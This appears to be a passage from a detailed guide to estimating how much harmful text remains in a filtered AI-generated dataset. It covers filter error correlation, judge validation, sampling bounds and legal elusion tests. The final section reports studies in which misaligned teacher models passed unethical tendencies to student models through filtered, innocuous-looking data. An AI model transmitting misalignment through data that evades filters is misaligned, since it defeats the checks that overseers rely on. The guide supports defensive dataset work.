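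| A passes | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

If the team deletes every text that either filter flags, it removes 700 harmful texts instead of 600, and 300 remain. B misses 75% of the 400 harmful texts that A missed. If the filters' errors had been independent, B would have missed 45% of them, and only 180 would remain.

### Why two filters miss the same texts

Filters tend to miss the same hard cases. Suppose that 500 of the harmful texts are blatant and 500 are subtle. Filter A flags all the blatant texts and 20% of the subtle ones, and filter B flags 85% of the blatant texts and 25% of the subtle ones. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each group, these rates produce exactly the table above, and all 300 texts that both filters miss are subtle.

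The format of a text can also make it hard for several filters to classify. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four guard models on 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and on versions that a language model had rewritten as stories. Human annotators gave the stories the same labels as the originals, but three of the four guards missed more of the harmful responses in story form.

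| Guard model | Harmful originals missed, of 50 | Harmful stories missed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 6 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 |

The study doesn't report whether the guards missed the same stories, and 50 harmful texts is a small sample. But a team that filters fiction with WildGuard would probably gain less from adding HarmBench's classifier than the results on ordinary responses suggest.

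Some filters also share an origin. According to the overview in *ReasoningShield* (2025), Aegis-Guard is a variant of Llama Guard, made by adding a small number of trainable parameters. Running both is closer to running two versions of one filter than to running two independent filters. Filters with similar category lists also have similar gaps. If two filters both lack a category for false legal advice, nearly all of it will pass both.

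Choosing filters from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models' wrong answers on standard benchmarks. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. A more accurate second filter will therefore make fewer errors, but it may share a larger proportion of them with the first.

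Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine language models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between two models' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

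effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. In the invented example, the correlation between A's and B's misses is 0.49, so the two filters are worth about 1.3 independent filters.

Kohli's task was not moderation, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of the errors are debatable. The panel also decided by majority vote, which did little or no better than the best single model. A team that deletes whatever any filter flags can't lose recall by adding a filter, but it will delete more harmless text.

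### Agreement between filters can mislead

The team can't see the 300 harmful texts that both filters missed. If it reads all the flagged texts, it learns only that A caught 600 harmful ones, B caught 550 and both caught 450. It might try to estimate the total number of harmful texts by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they marked.

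Here A does the marking. Of the 550 harmful texts that B caught, 450 (82%) were ones that A had also caught. If A caught 82% of all harmful texts, the total would be

600 × 550 / 450 = 733

The two filters together caught 700, so this estimate implies that they missed only 33, when they actually missed 300. The team would calculate a combined recall of 95%, but the true recall is 70%.

Capture-recapture assumes that filter A is as likely to catch a harmful text that filter B caught as any other harmful text. But B mostly catches blatant texts, which A is also good at catching. When the same texts are hard for both filters to catch, the method tends to underestimate the total number of harmful texts, and greater agreement on the easy texts makes the estimate look more reassuring.

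Sorting the flagged texts by difficulty can help. If the reader separates the blatant texts from the subtle ones, the formula gives 500 × 425 / 425 = 500 blatant texts and 100 × 125 / 25 = 500 subtle ones, for the correct total of 1,000. Sorting is unlikely to work this well on real texts. It also can't account for a kind of harm that neither filter can detect, because texts of that kind never appear in the counts.

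Low agreement doesn't prove that errors are independent. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran four classifiers on the same model outputs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was below 0.20 in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers attribute the two higher values, 0.33 and 0.38, to shared training data or similar designs. But one classifier was built to detect refusals and another to detect toxicity, so they can disagree without either being wrong, and they could still miss the same harmful texts.

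### Two classifiers on WildChat

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, based on real conversations, of how much a second classifier can add. The researchers collected over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, and ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on both sides of each one. OpenAI has since replaced the model behind the endpoint, so the figures don't describe the current version.

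| Share flagged | Detoxify | OpenAI's endpoint | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot's replies | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

OpenAI's endpoint alone flagged 5.18% of the replies. Adding Detoxify raised this to 6.58%, an increase of about a quarter. For users' messages, the increase was 73%.

Extra flags are useful only if they are correct. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, which is good evidence that the second classifier increased recall. They don't say how many examples they checked or exactly what share were toxic. They also set Detoxify's threshold low, at 0.1, so some of the gain may come from the threshold and not from differences between the classifiers. The endpoint classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual, so the gain could be quite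 different for other harms.

For the replies, capture-recapture gives a toxic share of 3.91 × 5.18 / 2.50 = 8.1%, which would mean both classifiers missed toxic text in about 1.5% of replies. Toxic replies that are hard for both classifiers to detect lower this estimate. False flags probably raise it, because they are more common among replies that only one classifier flagged. We can't tell which error is larger without labels for a sample of the replies that neither classifier flagged.

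### Validate a judge model against human labels

The second check can also be a judge model, a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is harmful. In *BELLS-O*, the best general models detected about as much harmful text as the best guard models. The prompt can include the team's own definition of harm, so the judge can cover harms that the first filter has no category for. But a judge with a different prompt is a different classifier, so no published figure will apply to the team's version.

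To validate a judge, the team runs it on texts that people have labeled without seeing its verdicts. These should not be texts the team used to improve the judge's prompt. A random sample would contain too few harmful texts, because 200 texts from a dataset with 1% harmful text would include about two. It is better to combine the test texts the team made to measure its first filter's recall with harmless texts from the dataset.

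Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used GPT-5-mini to judge whether 16,524 model-generated texts were hateful, because there were too many to read. They first tested the judge on an older dataset with human labels, where its recall was 91.8%. They then labeled 900 of the new texts by hand, 100 from each of the nine models that had written them. Their figures imply that about 235 of these were hateful, and that the judge missed 19 of them and wrongly flagged 59 other texts. Recall was again about 92%, with a 95% interval from 88% to 95%.

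The judge's performance varied widely around that average, depending on which model wrote the text and which group it was about. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 36% of the texts from OPT, an older Meta model, but on none of those from GPT-5-nano. On the older dataset, its F1 score was 75% for texts about Asian people and 96% for texts about Christians. For 124 texts in the new dataset, the judge gave an answer that was not one of the allowed labels. The researchers labeled those texts themselves and found that 70 were hateful. A script that deleted only texts labeled "hate" would have kept all 70.

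Some papers understate how often their judge misses harm because they divide its misses by all the responses checked instead of only the harmful ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives its judge a false negative rate of 9.6%, because the judge missed harm in 26 of 270 responses that experts checked. The paper's other figures imply that only about 195 of those were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. *SARSteer* (2025) likewise reports 3 misses in 500 responses, but only 186 were harmful, so its judge's miss rate was 1.6%, which is still very low. That judge also flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave related but harmless information.

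A high recall in such a test can still overstate what the judge will add. If the team has already deleted everything that filter A flagged, the only harmful texts the judge will see are those A missed, which are harder to catch than average. In the invented example, B catches 55% of all harmful texts but only 25% of A's misses. The relevant figure is therefore the judge's recall on the harmful test texts that A passed. If the test has 200 harmful texts, A misses 80 and the judge catches 20 of those, the judge's recall on A's misses is 25%, with an interval from 17% to 35%.

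### How far the error rates carry over

A team that has measured a judge's error rates can also use them to correct the share of texts the judge calls harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen formula, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 human-labeled answers to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That precision may be enough for a benchmark score but not for a dataset in which about 1% of texts are harmful.

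The best mix of harmful and harmless labeled texts depends on what the team wants to estimate. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, if a judge has 60% recall and a 2% false positive rate, the team would estimate a prevalence of 1% most precisely with about 28 harmless test texts for every harmful one. To estimate how much harmful text the judge misses, the team needs harmful test texts.

As with a moderation filter, the correction works only if the error rates from the test also hold for the dataset. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a reason to doubt that they will. In that paper, Mistral Large marked two other models' answers to biology questions. Its recall minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. The second figure was not clearly different from zero. The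 task was marking exam answers, but Becker and colleagues also found large differences between source models when judging hate speech. It is safer to validate a judge on text from the model that generated the dataset.

### Professional advice is a poor fit for judges

The invented team's answers about health, money and the law would be especially hard for judge models to assess. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge GPT-4o-mini's responses to requests for regulated advice and automated decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were much more lenient. The judges agreed more about responses to requests involving violence and other overt harm.

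GPT-4o-mini was also one of the judges. It gave the same safety verdict, apparently "safe", to every one of its own responses in this group, in all six languages tested. This consistency doesn't show that it could detect an unsafe answer. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell which judge was right. If the invented team deleted every answer that any of these judges flagged as unsafe, it could lose most of its answers on these subjects. A majority vote might keep nearly all of them, including those with the wrong eviction deadline.

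### When a second check is worth running

Running a second check is usually cheap. Becker and colleagues budgeted $15 for their judge. The main cost comes from its false positives.

Suppose filter B, like filter A, flags 2% of the harmless texts, and A had already flagged half of those. B then flags 1,090 more texts, of which 100 are harmful and 990 harmless. If the team deletes them all, the residual rate falls from 0.41% to 0.31%. The team loses about ten harmless texts for each harmful one it removes, compared with about three for filter A.

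A judge can wrongly flag more harmless texts. Becker and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged about 9% of the texts that were not hateful. At that rate, it would flag about 8,800 of the 99,000 harmless texts in the invented dataset. Many of the texts in their test were replies to prompts about hateful views, though, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary answers.

In about 18 hours, one person could read the 1,090 extra texts that B flags and delete only the 100 harmful ones. Reading 1,090 texts chosen at random from those that A passed would turn up only four or five harmful ones. A second filter can therefore be well worth running to choose texts for people to read, even if it flags too much harmless text for automatic deletion. The harmful texts it finds also show what kinds of harm filter A misses.

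Before adding B, the team should use the raw scores it saved for its test texts to check whether lowering A's threshold would work as well. If a lower threshold also catches 100 more harmful texts for 990 more false positives, B offers no advantage over it. B is more likely to help with harmful texts that A scores close to zero, since a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a large part of the dataset.

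A second filter with lower recall can be the better choice if it catches more of the harmful texts that the first filter missed. Suppose filter C catches only 250 of the 1,000 harmful texts, but A missed 200 of those. Together, A and C catch 800, compared with 700 for A and B. A detector for personal data might have this pattern if many of A's misses contain home addresses. If C's false positive rate is no higher than B's, the team should choose C.

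## Have people review a sample of the passed texts

The hypothetical team can't tell from its filters how much harmful text they all missed, so people have to read a sample of the texts that passed. With 60% recall, 97,420 texts pass, and 400 of them are harmful. Reading all 2,580 flagged texts instead would reveal every false positive but none of those 400.

### How to run the review

The reviewers need a written definition of harm before they start. The list of harms from the coverage table is a good basis, but each entry needs a sentence on where the harm begins and an example from each side of that line. "Dangerous medical advice" could mean any wrong dose or only a dose likely to injure someone, and two reviewers who understand it differently will count different texts. When the definition doesn't settle whether a text is harmful, the reviewers should write down what they decided and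 recheck similar texts they have already read.

The definition of harm also determines who can review the texts. If the team wants to say anything about false legal advice, for example, a lawyer has to read a sample of the legal answers.

The team should draw the sample at random from the final dataset, after all deletions, so that every text has the same chance of selection. It should not take the first 300 lines of the file, because they may all come from one batch of prompts. It should also not take ten answers to each of 30 prompts, because if harm depends mostly on the prompt, those 300 texts provide little more information than 30 texts from different prompts.

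At least two people should read each text without seeing each other's verdicts or the filter's scores. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, a guide for lawyers, warn that reviewers are influenced by knowing which pile a document came from, and even by the order in which they see documents. Reviewers who know that every text passed the filter will probably expect to find nothing. The team can remove that clue by mixing in some flagged texts, which it should exclude when calculating the result. The team should save each verdict before the reviewers discuss their disagreements, and save the final decision separately.

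Some of the texts may be upsetting, so reviewers should know beforehand what they might read. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used a consent form to warn raters that they would see conversations in which people had deliberately provoked the chatbot. Reviewers should also be free to take breaks, skip a text or stop altogether. A skipped text should go to someone else and stay logged as unreviewed until that person has read it. If the team dropped skipped texts or counted them as harmless, it would probably miss some of the worst ones.

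### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the reviewers read 300 passed texts and find nothing harmful. The rule of three, which gave the bound for a filter that flags nothing, works here too. It comes from finding the harmful share p at which n randomly chosen texts would all be harmless only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

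p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. In one of their examples, retold in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), none of 167 patients had a reaction, so the true rate could be as high as 1.8%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement in drug development when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect.

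For the team's sample of 300 texts, the bound is 1%, or about 970 of the 97,420 texts. The table shows how the bound changes with sample size, and how long one reader would take at a minute per text.

| Texts read, none harmful | 95% upper bound | Harmful texts that could remain | Reading time | Chance of a clean sample if 400 are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,900 | 1.7 hours | 66% |
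| 300 | 1% | 970 | 5 hours | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 290 | 17 hours | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97 | 50 hours | less than 0.001% |

If the dataset contains 400 harmful texts, a sample of 300 will include none of them 29% of the time. A sample of 3,000 would almost always include some. Reviewers would find about 12, and from that they would estimate the total at between 220 and 680.

The bound depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size. Three hundred clean texts support a bound of 1% whether the dataset has 10,000 texts or 10 million, although 1% of 10 million is 100,000 texts. The rule also works for subgroups, but each one needs its own sample. If only 15 of the 300 texts are legal answers, the review provides very little evidence about legal answers, even if a lawyer read them.

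The rule of three applies only if the team would have reported the first sample whatever it contained. If the team in the example instead deleted any harmful texts it found and drew another sample, it would have an 82% chance of getting a clean sample of 300 within five tries, with nearly all of the 400 harmful texts still in the dataset. If the reviewers find one harmful text, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so one in 300 gives an upper bound of 1.6%. If they find two, the 3 becomes about 6.3.

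Statistical software may give an upper limit of 1.2% instead of 1% for the clean sample. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a count of zero has no lower end, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. Either figure is fine as long as the team says which one it used.

The figure of 970 harmful texts is an upper bound, not an estimate. A team that plans as if 970 remained is ignoring whatever else it knows, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and use all the available information. For example, the calculation from the number of flags gave 200 harmful texts if recall was 80% and 636 if it was 56%. Suppose the team considered the two figures equally likely before the review. A sample of 300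 has a 54% chance of containing no harmful texts if 200 remain and a 14% chance if 636 remain. By Bayes' rule, finding none raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 79%. This is useful evidence, but it leaves a substantial chance, about one in five, that the higher figure is right.

### Reviewers miss harmful texts too

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, recommends asking two questions when a study reports no side effects: how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three covers only the number. If reviewers recognise a share s of the harmful texts they read, a clean sample bounds s × p instead of p, and the upper bound becomes

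p ≈ 3/(s × n)

If reviewers miss 20% of harmful texts, s = 0.8. Finding no harmful texts in a sample of 300 then gives an upper bound of 1.25%, or about 1,200 texts, instead of 1%, or 970 texts. The chance that they find nothing when 400 of the passed texts are harmful rises from 29% to 37%. To lower the bound to 1% again, they would have to read 375 texts and find none harmful.

A miss rate of 20% may be optimistic. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies of people searching for documents relevant to a lawsuit, in which reviewers found, on average, 59%, 50% and 52% of the relevant documents. These figures count any disagreement with the reference labels as an error, even where the labels were wrong. Relevance to a lawsuit is often harder to judge than whether a text contains a threat, but it may be no harder to judge than whether a polite paragraph about diet is dangerous. At a miss rate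 of 50%, the bound from 300 clean texts doubles from 1% to 2%.

The team can measure the reviewers' recall, s, by planting texts it already knows to be harmful in the sample. It should use the harmful texts that its first filter passed when it was tested, because these are most like the texts the reviewers are looking for. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted texts, the true value of s could still be as low as 67%, which would put the bound at about 1.5%.

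Planted texts also help to identify careless reviewers. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. Without planted texts, the second sign wouldn't help the invented team, because a conscientious reviewer of texts that are 99.6% harmless may also mark every one "harmless". If the team plants 50 harmful texts, a reviewer who marks everything "harmless" can be identified because they missed all 50.

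A second reviewer reduces misses, but two people tend to miss the same subtle texts, as two filters do. The team should therefore measure the pair's recall on the planted texts instead of multiplying their individual miss rates.

### Reading more of the suspicious texts

A random sample consists mostly of texts that nobody would suspect. The team can use its time better by dividing the passed texts into groups, called strata, and reading a larger share of the suspicious ones. For example, it could use the first filter's raw scores and the second filter's flags to put the 5,000 most suspicious passed texts in one stratum and the rest in another, then draw a random sample from each.

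| Stratum, invented example | Texts | Read | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 5,000 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 250 |
| All others | 92,420 | 600 | 1 (0.17%) | 154 |
| Total | 97,420 | 1,000 | 21 | 404 |

The team must calculate a separate estimate for each stratum, multiplying the harmful share of its sample by the stratum's size, and then add the estimates. If the team pooled the samples, it would use the 21 harmful texts in 1,000 to estimate a total of about 2,050, five times too many, because the suspicious texts make up 40% of the sample but only 5% of the dataset.

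The total of 404 is very close to the true figure of 400, but the team would be lucky to get so close. The estimate of 154 for the large stratum comes from a single harmful text. If the reviewers had drawn a harmless text in its place, the estimate would have been zero. With one harmful text in 600, the one-sided 95% upper bound for the stratum is 0.79%, or about 730 texts. The estimate for the suspicious stratum is much more precise, with a 95% interval from about 160 to 380.

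The stratified sample is still better than a simple random sample of 1,000, which would contain about four harmful texts. The stratified sample contains 21, enough to show what the filter tends to miss. It also estimates the total number of harmful texts somewhat more precisely, with a standard error of about 160 instead of 200.

In the suspicious stratum, the team can read the remaining 4,600 texts in about 77 hours and can expect to find about 230 more harmful ones to delete. Reading all of the other 92,420 texts isn't practical, so the best way to reduce the uncertainty there is to enlarge the sample. If the team read 3,000 of those texts instead of 600 and found harm at the same rate (five texts), the upper bound on the number of harmful texts in that stratum would fall from 730 to about 320.

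Neither sample is a good way to find a rare kind of harm. Grossman and Cormack recommend also searching the discarded documents for specific things the process might have missed. The invented team could search its health answers for "fast" and "calories" and read the results. It can't base an estimate on them, because it chose where to look, but the search may find 50 dangerous diets that a random sample of 1,000 would most likely have missed. When reviewers find an unexpected kind of harmful text, the team should search for others like it before doing anything else.

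### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have used a similar check for years. In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the case. When there are millions of documents, lawyers select them with keyword searches or a classifier trained on examples, and nobody reads most of the rest. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents that weren't selected and calculate the share that were relevant after all. This share, called elusion, corresponds to the residual rate of a moderation filter.

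A court dispute over the price of the drug Acthar shows why one side might prefer not to run the test. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs had reason to believe that certain kinds of documents were missing. The plaintiffs, who couldn't see the discarded documents, wanted a random sample of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required the sample in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). Lawyers must certify that a disclosure is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", and the judge considered the sample part of such an inquiry. He also stressed that disclosure need not be perfect, and noted that the defendants had given no evidence that sampling would be too expensive, as they claimed. A reader of a dataset paper is in much the same position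 as the plaintiffs, because the authors hold the texts and know how they checked them.

The court accepted a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which is 2,399 documents by the usual formula. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on the profession's "odd fixation" with this number. Grossman and Cormack point out that the margin means 2 percentage points of the whole pile, which is useless when the share being estimated is far below 2%. For the invented team's passed texts, 2 points would be almost 2,000 texts, five times the number that are harmful. The sample is more informative than the 2% margin suggests. If the team read 2,400 passed texts and found ten harmful ones, the confidence interval would run from 0.23% to 0.77%, but the team could calculate this only after the review.

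They also warn against treating low elusion as a sign of success. If 1% of the documents are relevant and a search finds none of them, elusion is still only 1%. The dataset that was "99% clean" before anyone filtered it had the same problem. Lawyers can multiply the elusion rate by the number of discarded documents to get the number of relevant documents the search missed, and compare that with the number it found.

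A more recent criticism is that the test samples only the unread documents. Douglas Forrest makes this argument in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published in 2026 by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic documents. In a typical review, software ranks the documents, people mark the top ones relevant or not, and the rest go unread. Forrest imagines a case with five million documents. The reviewers mark 250,000 relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and a sample of the four million unread documents suggests that 80,000 of those are relevant. Recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that 10% of those marked relevant were irrelevant, and that 40% of those marked irrelevant were relevant. The true recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

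Forrest has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and invented these numbers to make the point. But a real review produced a similar gap. Forrest quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier classifications, and estimated recall at 64%. The human reviewers had wrongly rejected many of the relevant documents, which the elusion test did not cover.

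Courts have started to ask for more than an elusion sample. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) covers a dispute over how the defendant in a case about insulin prices should validate its review. According to Forrest, the judge rejected the defendant's plan to rely on an elusion sample and ordered a method from an earlier case about chicken prices. In that method, as ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* describes it, an expert judges a mix of 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read, without being told which are which. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, likewise hold that a recall estimate is valid only if the judgements behind it are independent of the process under test.

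The invented team could make the mistake that Forrest describes if it has someone read the flagged texts and restore those that seem harmless to the dataset. The filter flagged 600 harmful texts. If the reader mistakes 20% of them for harmless, 120 return to the dataset, which then contains 520 harmful texts instead of 400. A sample drawn only from the texts that originally passed would include none of the 120. The team should therefore treat the restored texts as another stratum and have a different person read a sample of them.

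The standard for an adequate legal document review is too low for some kinds of harmful text. Grossman and Cormack consider an estimated recall of 70% consistent with an adequate review, because a single qualified reviewer working without quality control or software is unlikely to do better. At that recall, a team with 1,000 harmful texts would keep 300 of them, which may be tolerable for mild insults but not for instructions for making a weapon.

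### When reviewers disagree

People disagree about which texts are harmful, although everything so far assumes that a text is either harmful or not and that a careful reader can tell. To build the DICES dataset, which shows how often they disagree, Aroyo and colleagues took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and had every rater judge the last reply in each. The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any of them counted as "unsafe". After the researchers removed careless raters, 104 remained. About a third of their verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

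A safety expert at the company also labeled each conversation, and a group of five other experts checked the label. The experts' label differed from the majority view of the raters in 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30%, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in 4%. Deleting only the conversations that the majority considered unsafe would have left in about 105 that the experts considered unsafe.

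The experts aren't necessarily right. They write the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter definition. The majority view also leaves out many raters' concerns, because a conversation that 50 of the 104 raters called unsafe still counts as safe. The researchers chose provocative conversations, half of them already labeled unsafe, so reviewers of ordinary answers would disagree much less often overall, though they may disagree just as much about the few that might be harmful. Grossman and Cormack report that even equally qualified lawyers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time.

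Disagreement between reviewers can change the invented team's results considerably. Suppose two reviewers read the 400 suspicious texts. One marks 22 as harmful and the other 19, and they agree on 14. After discussing the other 13, they decide that six are harmful, which gives the total of 20 in the table above.

| Rule for counting a text as harmful | Harmful, of 400 | Estimate for the 5,000 suspicious texts |
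|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers marked it | 14 | 175 |
| The reviewers agreed after discussion | 20 | 250 |
| Either reviewer marked it | 27 | 338 |

The choice of rule changes the estimate almost as much as chance does. The team should pick one before the review and report all three counts. If it wants to rule out harm, the cautious choice is to count every text that either reviewer marked. The team shouldn't rely on the overall agreement rate, which is 97% here because both reviewers accepted 373 of the texts. They agreed on only about half of the 27 texts that at least one of them marked.

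Reviewers sometimes disagree because the definition is vague, in which case they can fix it and reread the affected texts, or because one of them was tired. But some disagreements remain because people sincerely differ. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they can't yet cleanly separate these from mistakes. They cite earlier research in which Black and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from other raters. If many of a dataset's texts concern a particular group, reviewers from that group may notice harm that others would miss, and a majority vote could discard what they noticed.

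### When to read every text

A team with a small dataset can review every passed text instead of a sample. At a minute each, one person can read 3,000 short answers in 50 hours. More careful review takes longer, with a median of two minutes per conversation in DICES for the full set of questions. At a minute each, the 97,420 passed texts in the invented example would take one reader 1,624 hours, or about 40 working weeks. Having two people read each text would double the hours. Few teams will pay for this, but it could be worthwhile for a dataset that children will use, or one in which a single bad text could do serious damage.

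When reviewers have read a large share of a small dataset, the limit from the rule of three is higher than it needs to be. Suppose a team reads a random 300 of its 600 texts and finds no harm. If five of the 600 were harmful, the chance that all five fell in the unread half would be about 3%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most four harmful texts remain, whereas the rule of three would give a limit of six.

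Reading every text removes sampling uncertainty but not the reviewers' errors. If one person read all 97,420 texts and missed 20% of the harmful ones, 80 of the 400 would remain. If they missed 50%, as some legal reviewers did, 200 would remain. Planted texts are just as useful in a complete review as in a sample because they provide the only estimate of what the readers missed. Reading texts one at a time also won't reveal a harm that nobody on the team knows enough to recognise, or a stereotype that appears only when someone counts how many of the doctors are men.

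## Check whether text that is safe to read is safe to train on

Suppose people read every one of the invented team's texts and remove everything they consider harmful. As far as anyone can tell, the dataset is then safe to read. But if the team releases it for training, what a language model learns from it also matters. People can't find that out by reading the texts one at a time, because a model learns patterns across thousands of examples, including some that no reader would notice.

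### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They then had the teacher continue sequences of numbers and fine-tuned (further trained) a second model, the student, on the results. The student never received the instruction.

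The researchers kept only answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter removed 23 to 38% of the answers and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The students still picked up the trait. The students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher that had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

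Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, meaning models that tend to give unethical or dangerous answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still gave harmful answers more often. A moderation filter could not have prevented this, because a list of ordinary numbers contains nothing harmful and the filter would be right to pass it.

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones are associated with a trait.

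### Why a shared base model matters

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were versions of the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) towards the teacher's.

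A simplified case shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small vector d. On any set of inputs, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. A small step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's parameters in proportion to JᵀJd. The component of that change in the direction of the teacher is proportional to

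d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from a different base model, d is no longer small and the argument fails. The theorem also doesn't determine how far the student moves or whether a particular trait will become noticeable.

### Ordinary prose can carry traits too

The invented team's dataset consists of prose, and Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested prose directly in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, then had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A language model checked each paraphrase and discarded any that changed the meaning. Student models trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences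 insulted dolphins. Of the other four animals, eagles gained 11 points, two gained less than 3, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. The teacher models had been trained to give bad advice or criticism about medicine or sport. They then answered harmless questions on a wide range of subjects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any misaligned answers. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers on the subjects where the teachers had been trained to respond badly.

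| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.7% |
| Student trained on the teachers' filtered answers | 57.6% |
| Student trained on the teachers' maths solutions | 25.6% |
| Teachers | 83.3% |

Mildly bad advice that the filter missed might explain part of the 57.6%, but maths solutions seem less likely to contain any. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe training depends on whether the teacher is aligned as well as on what the data contains.

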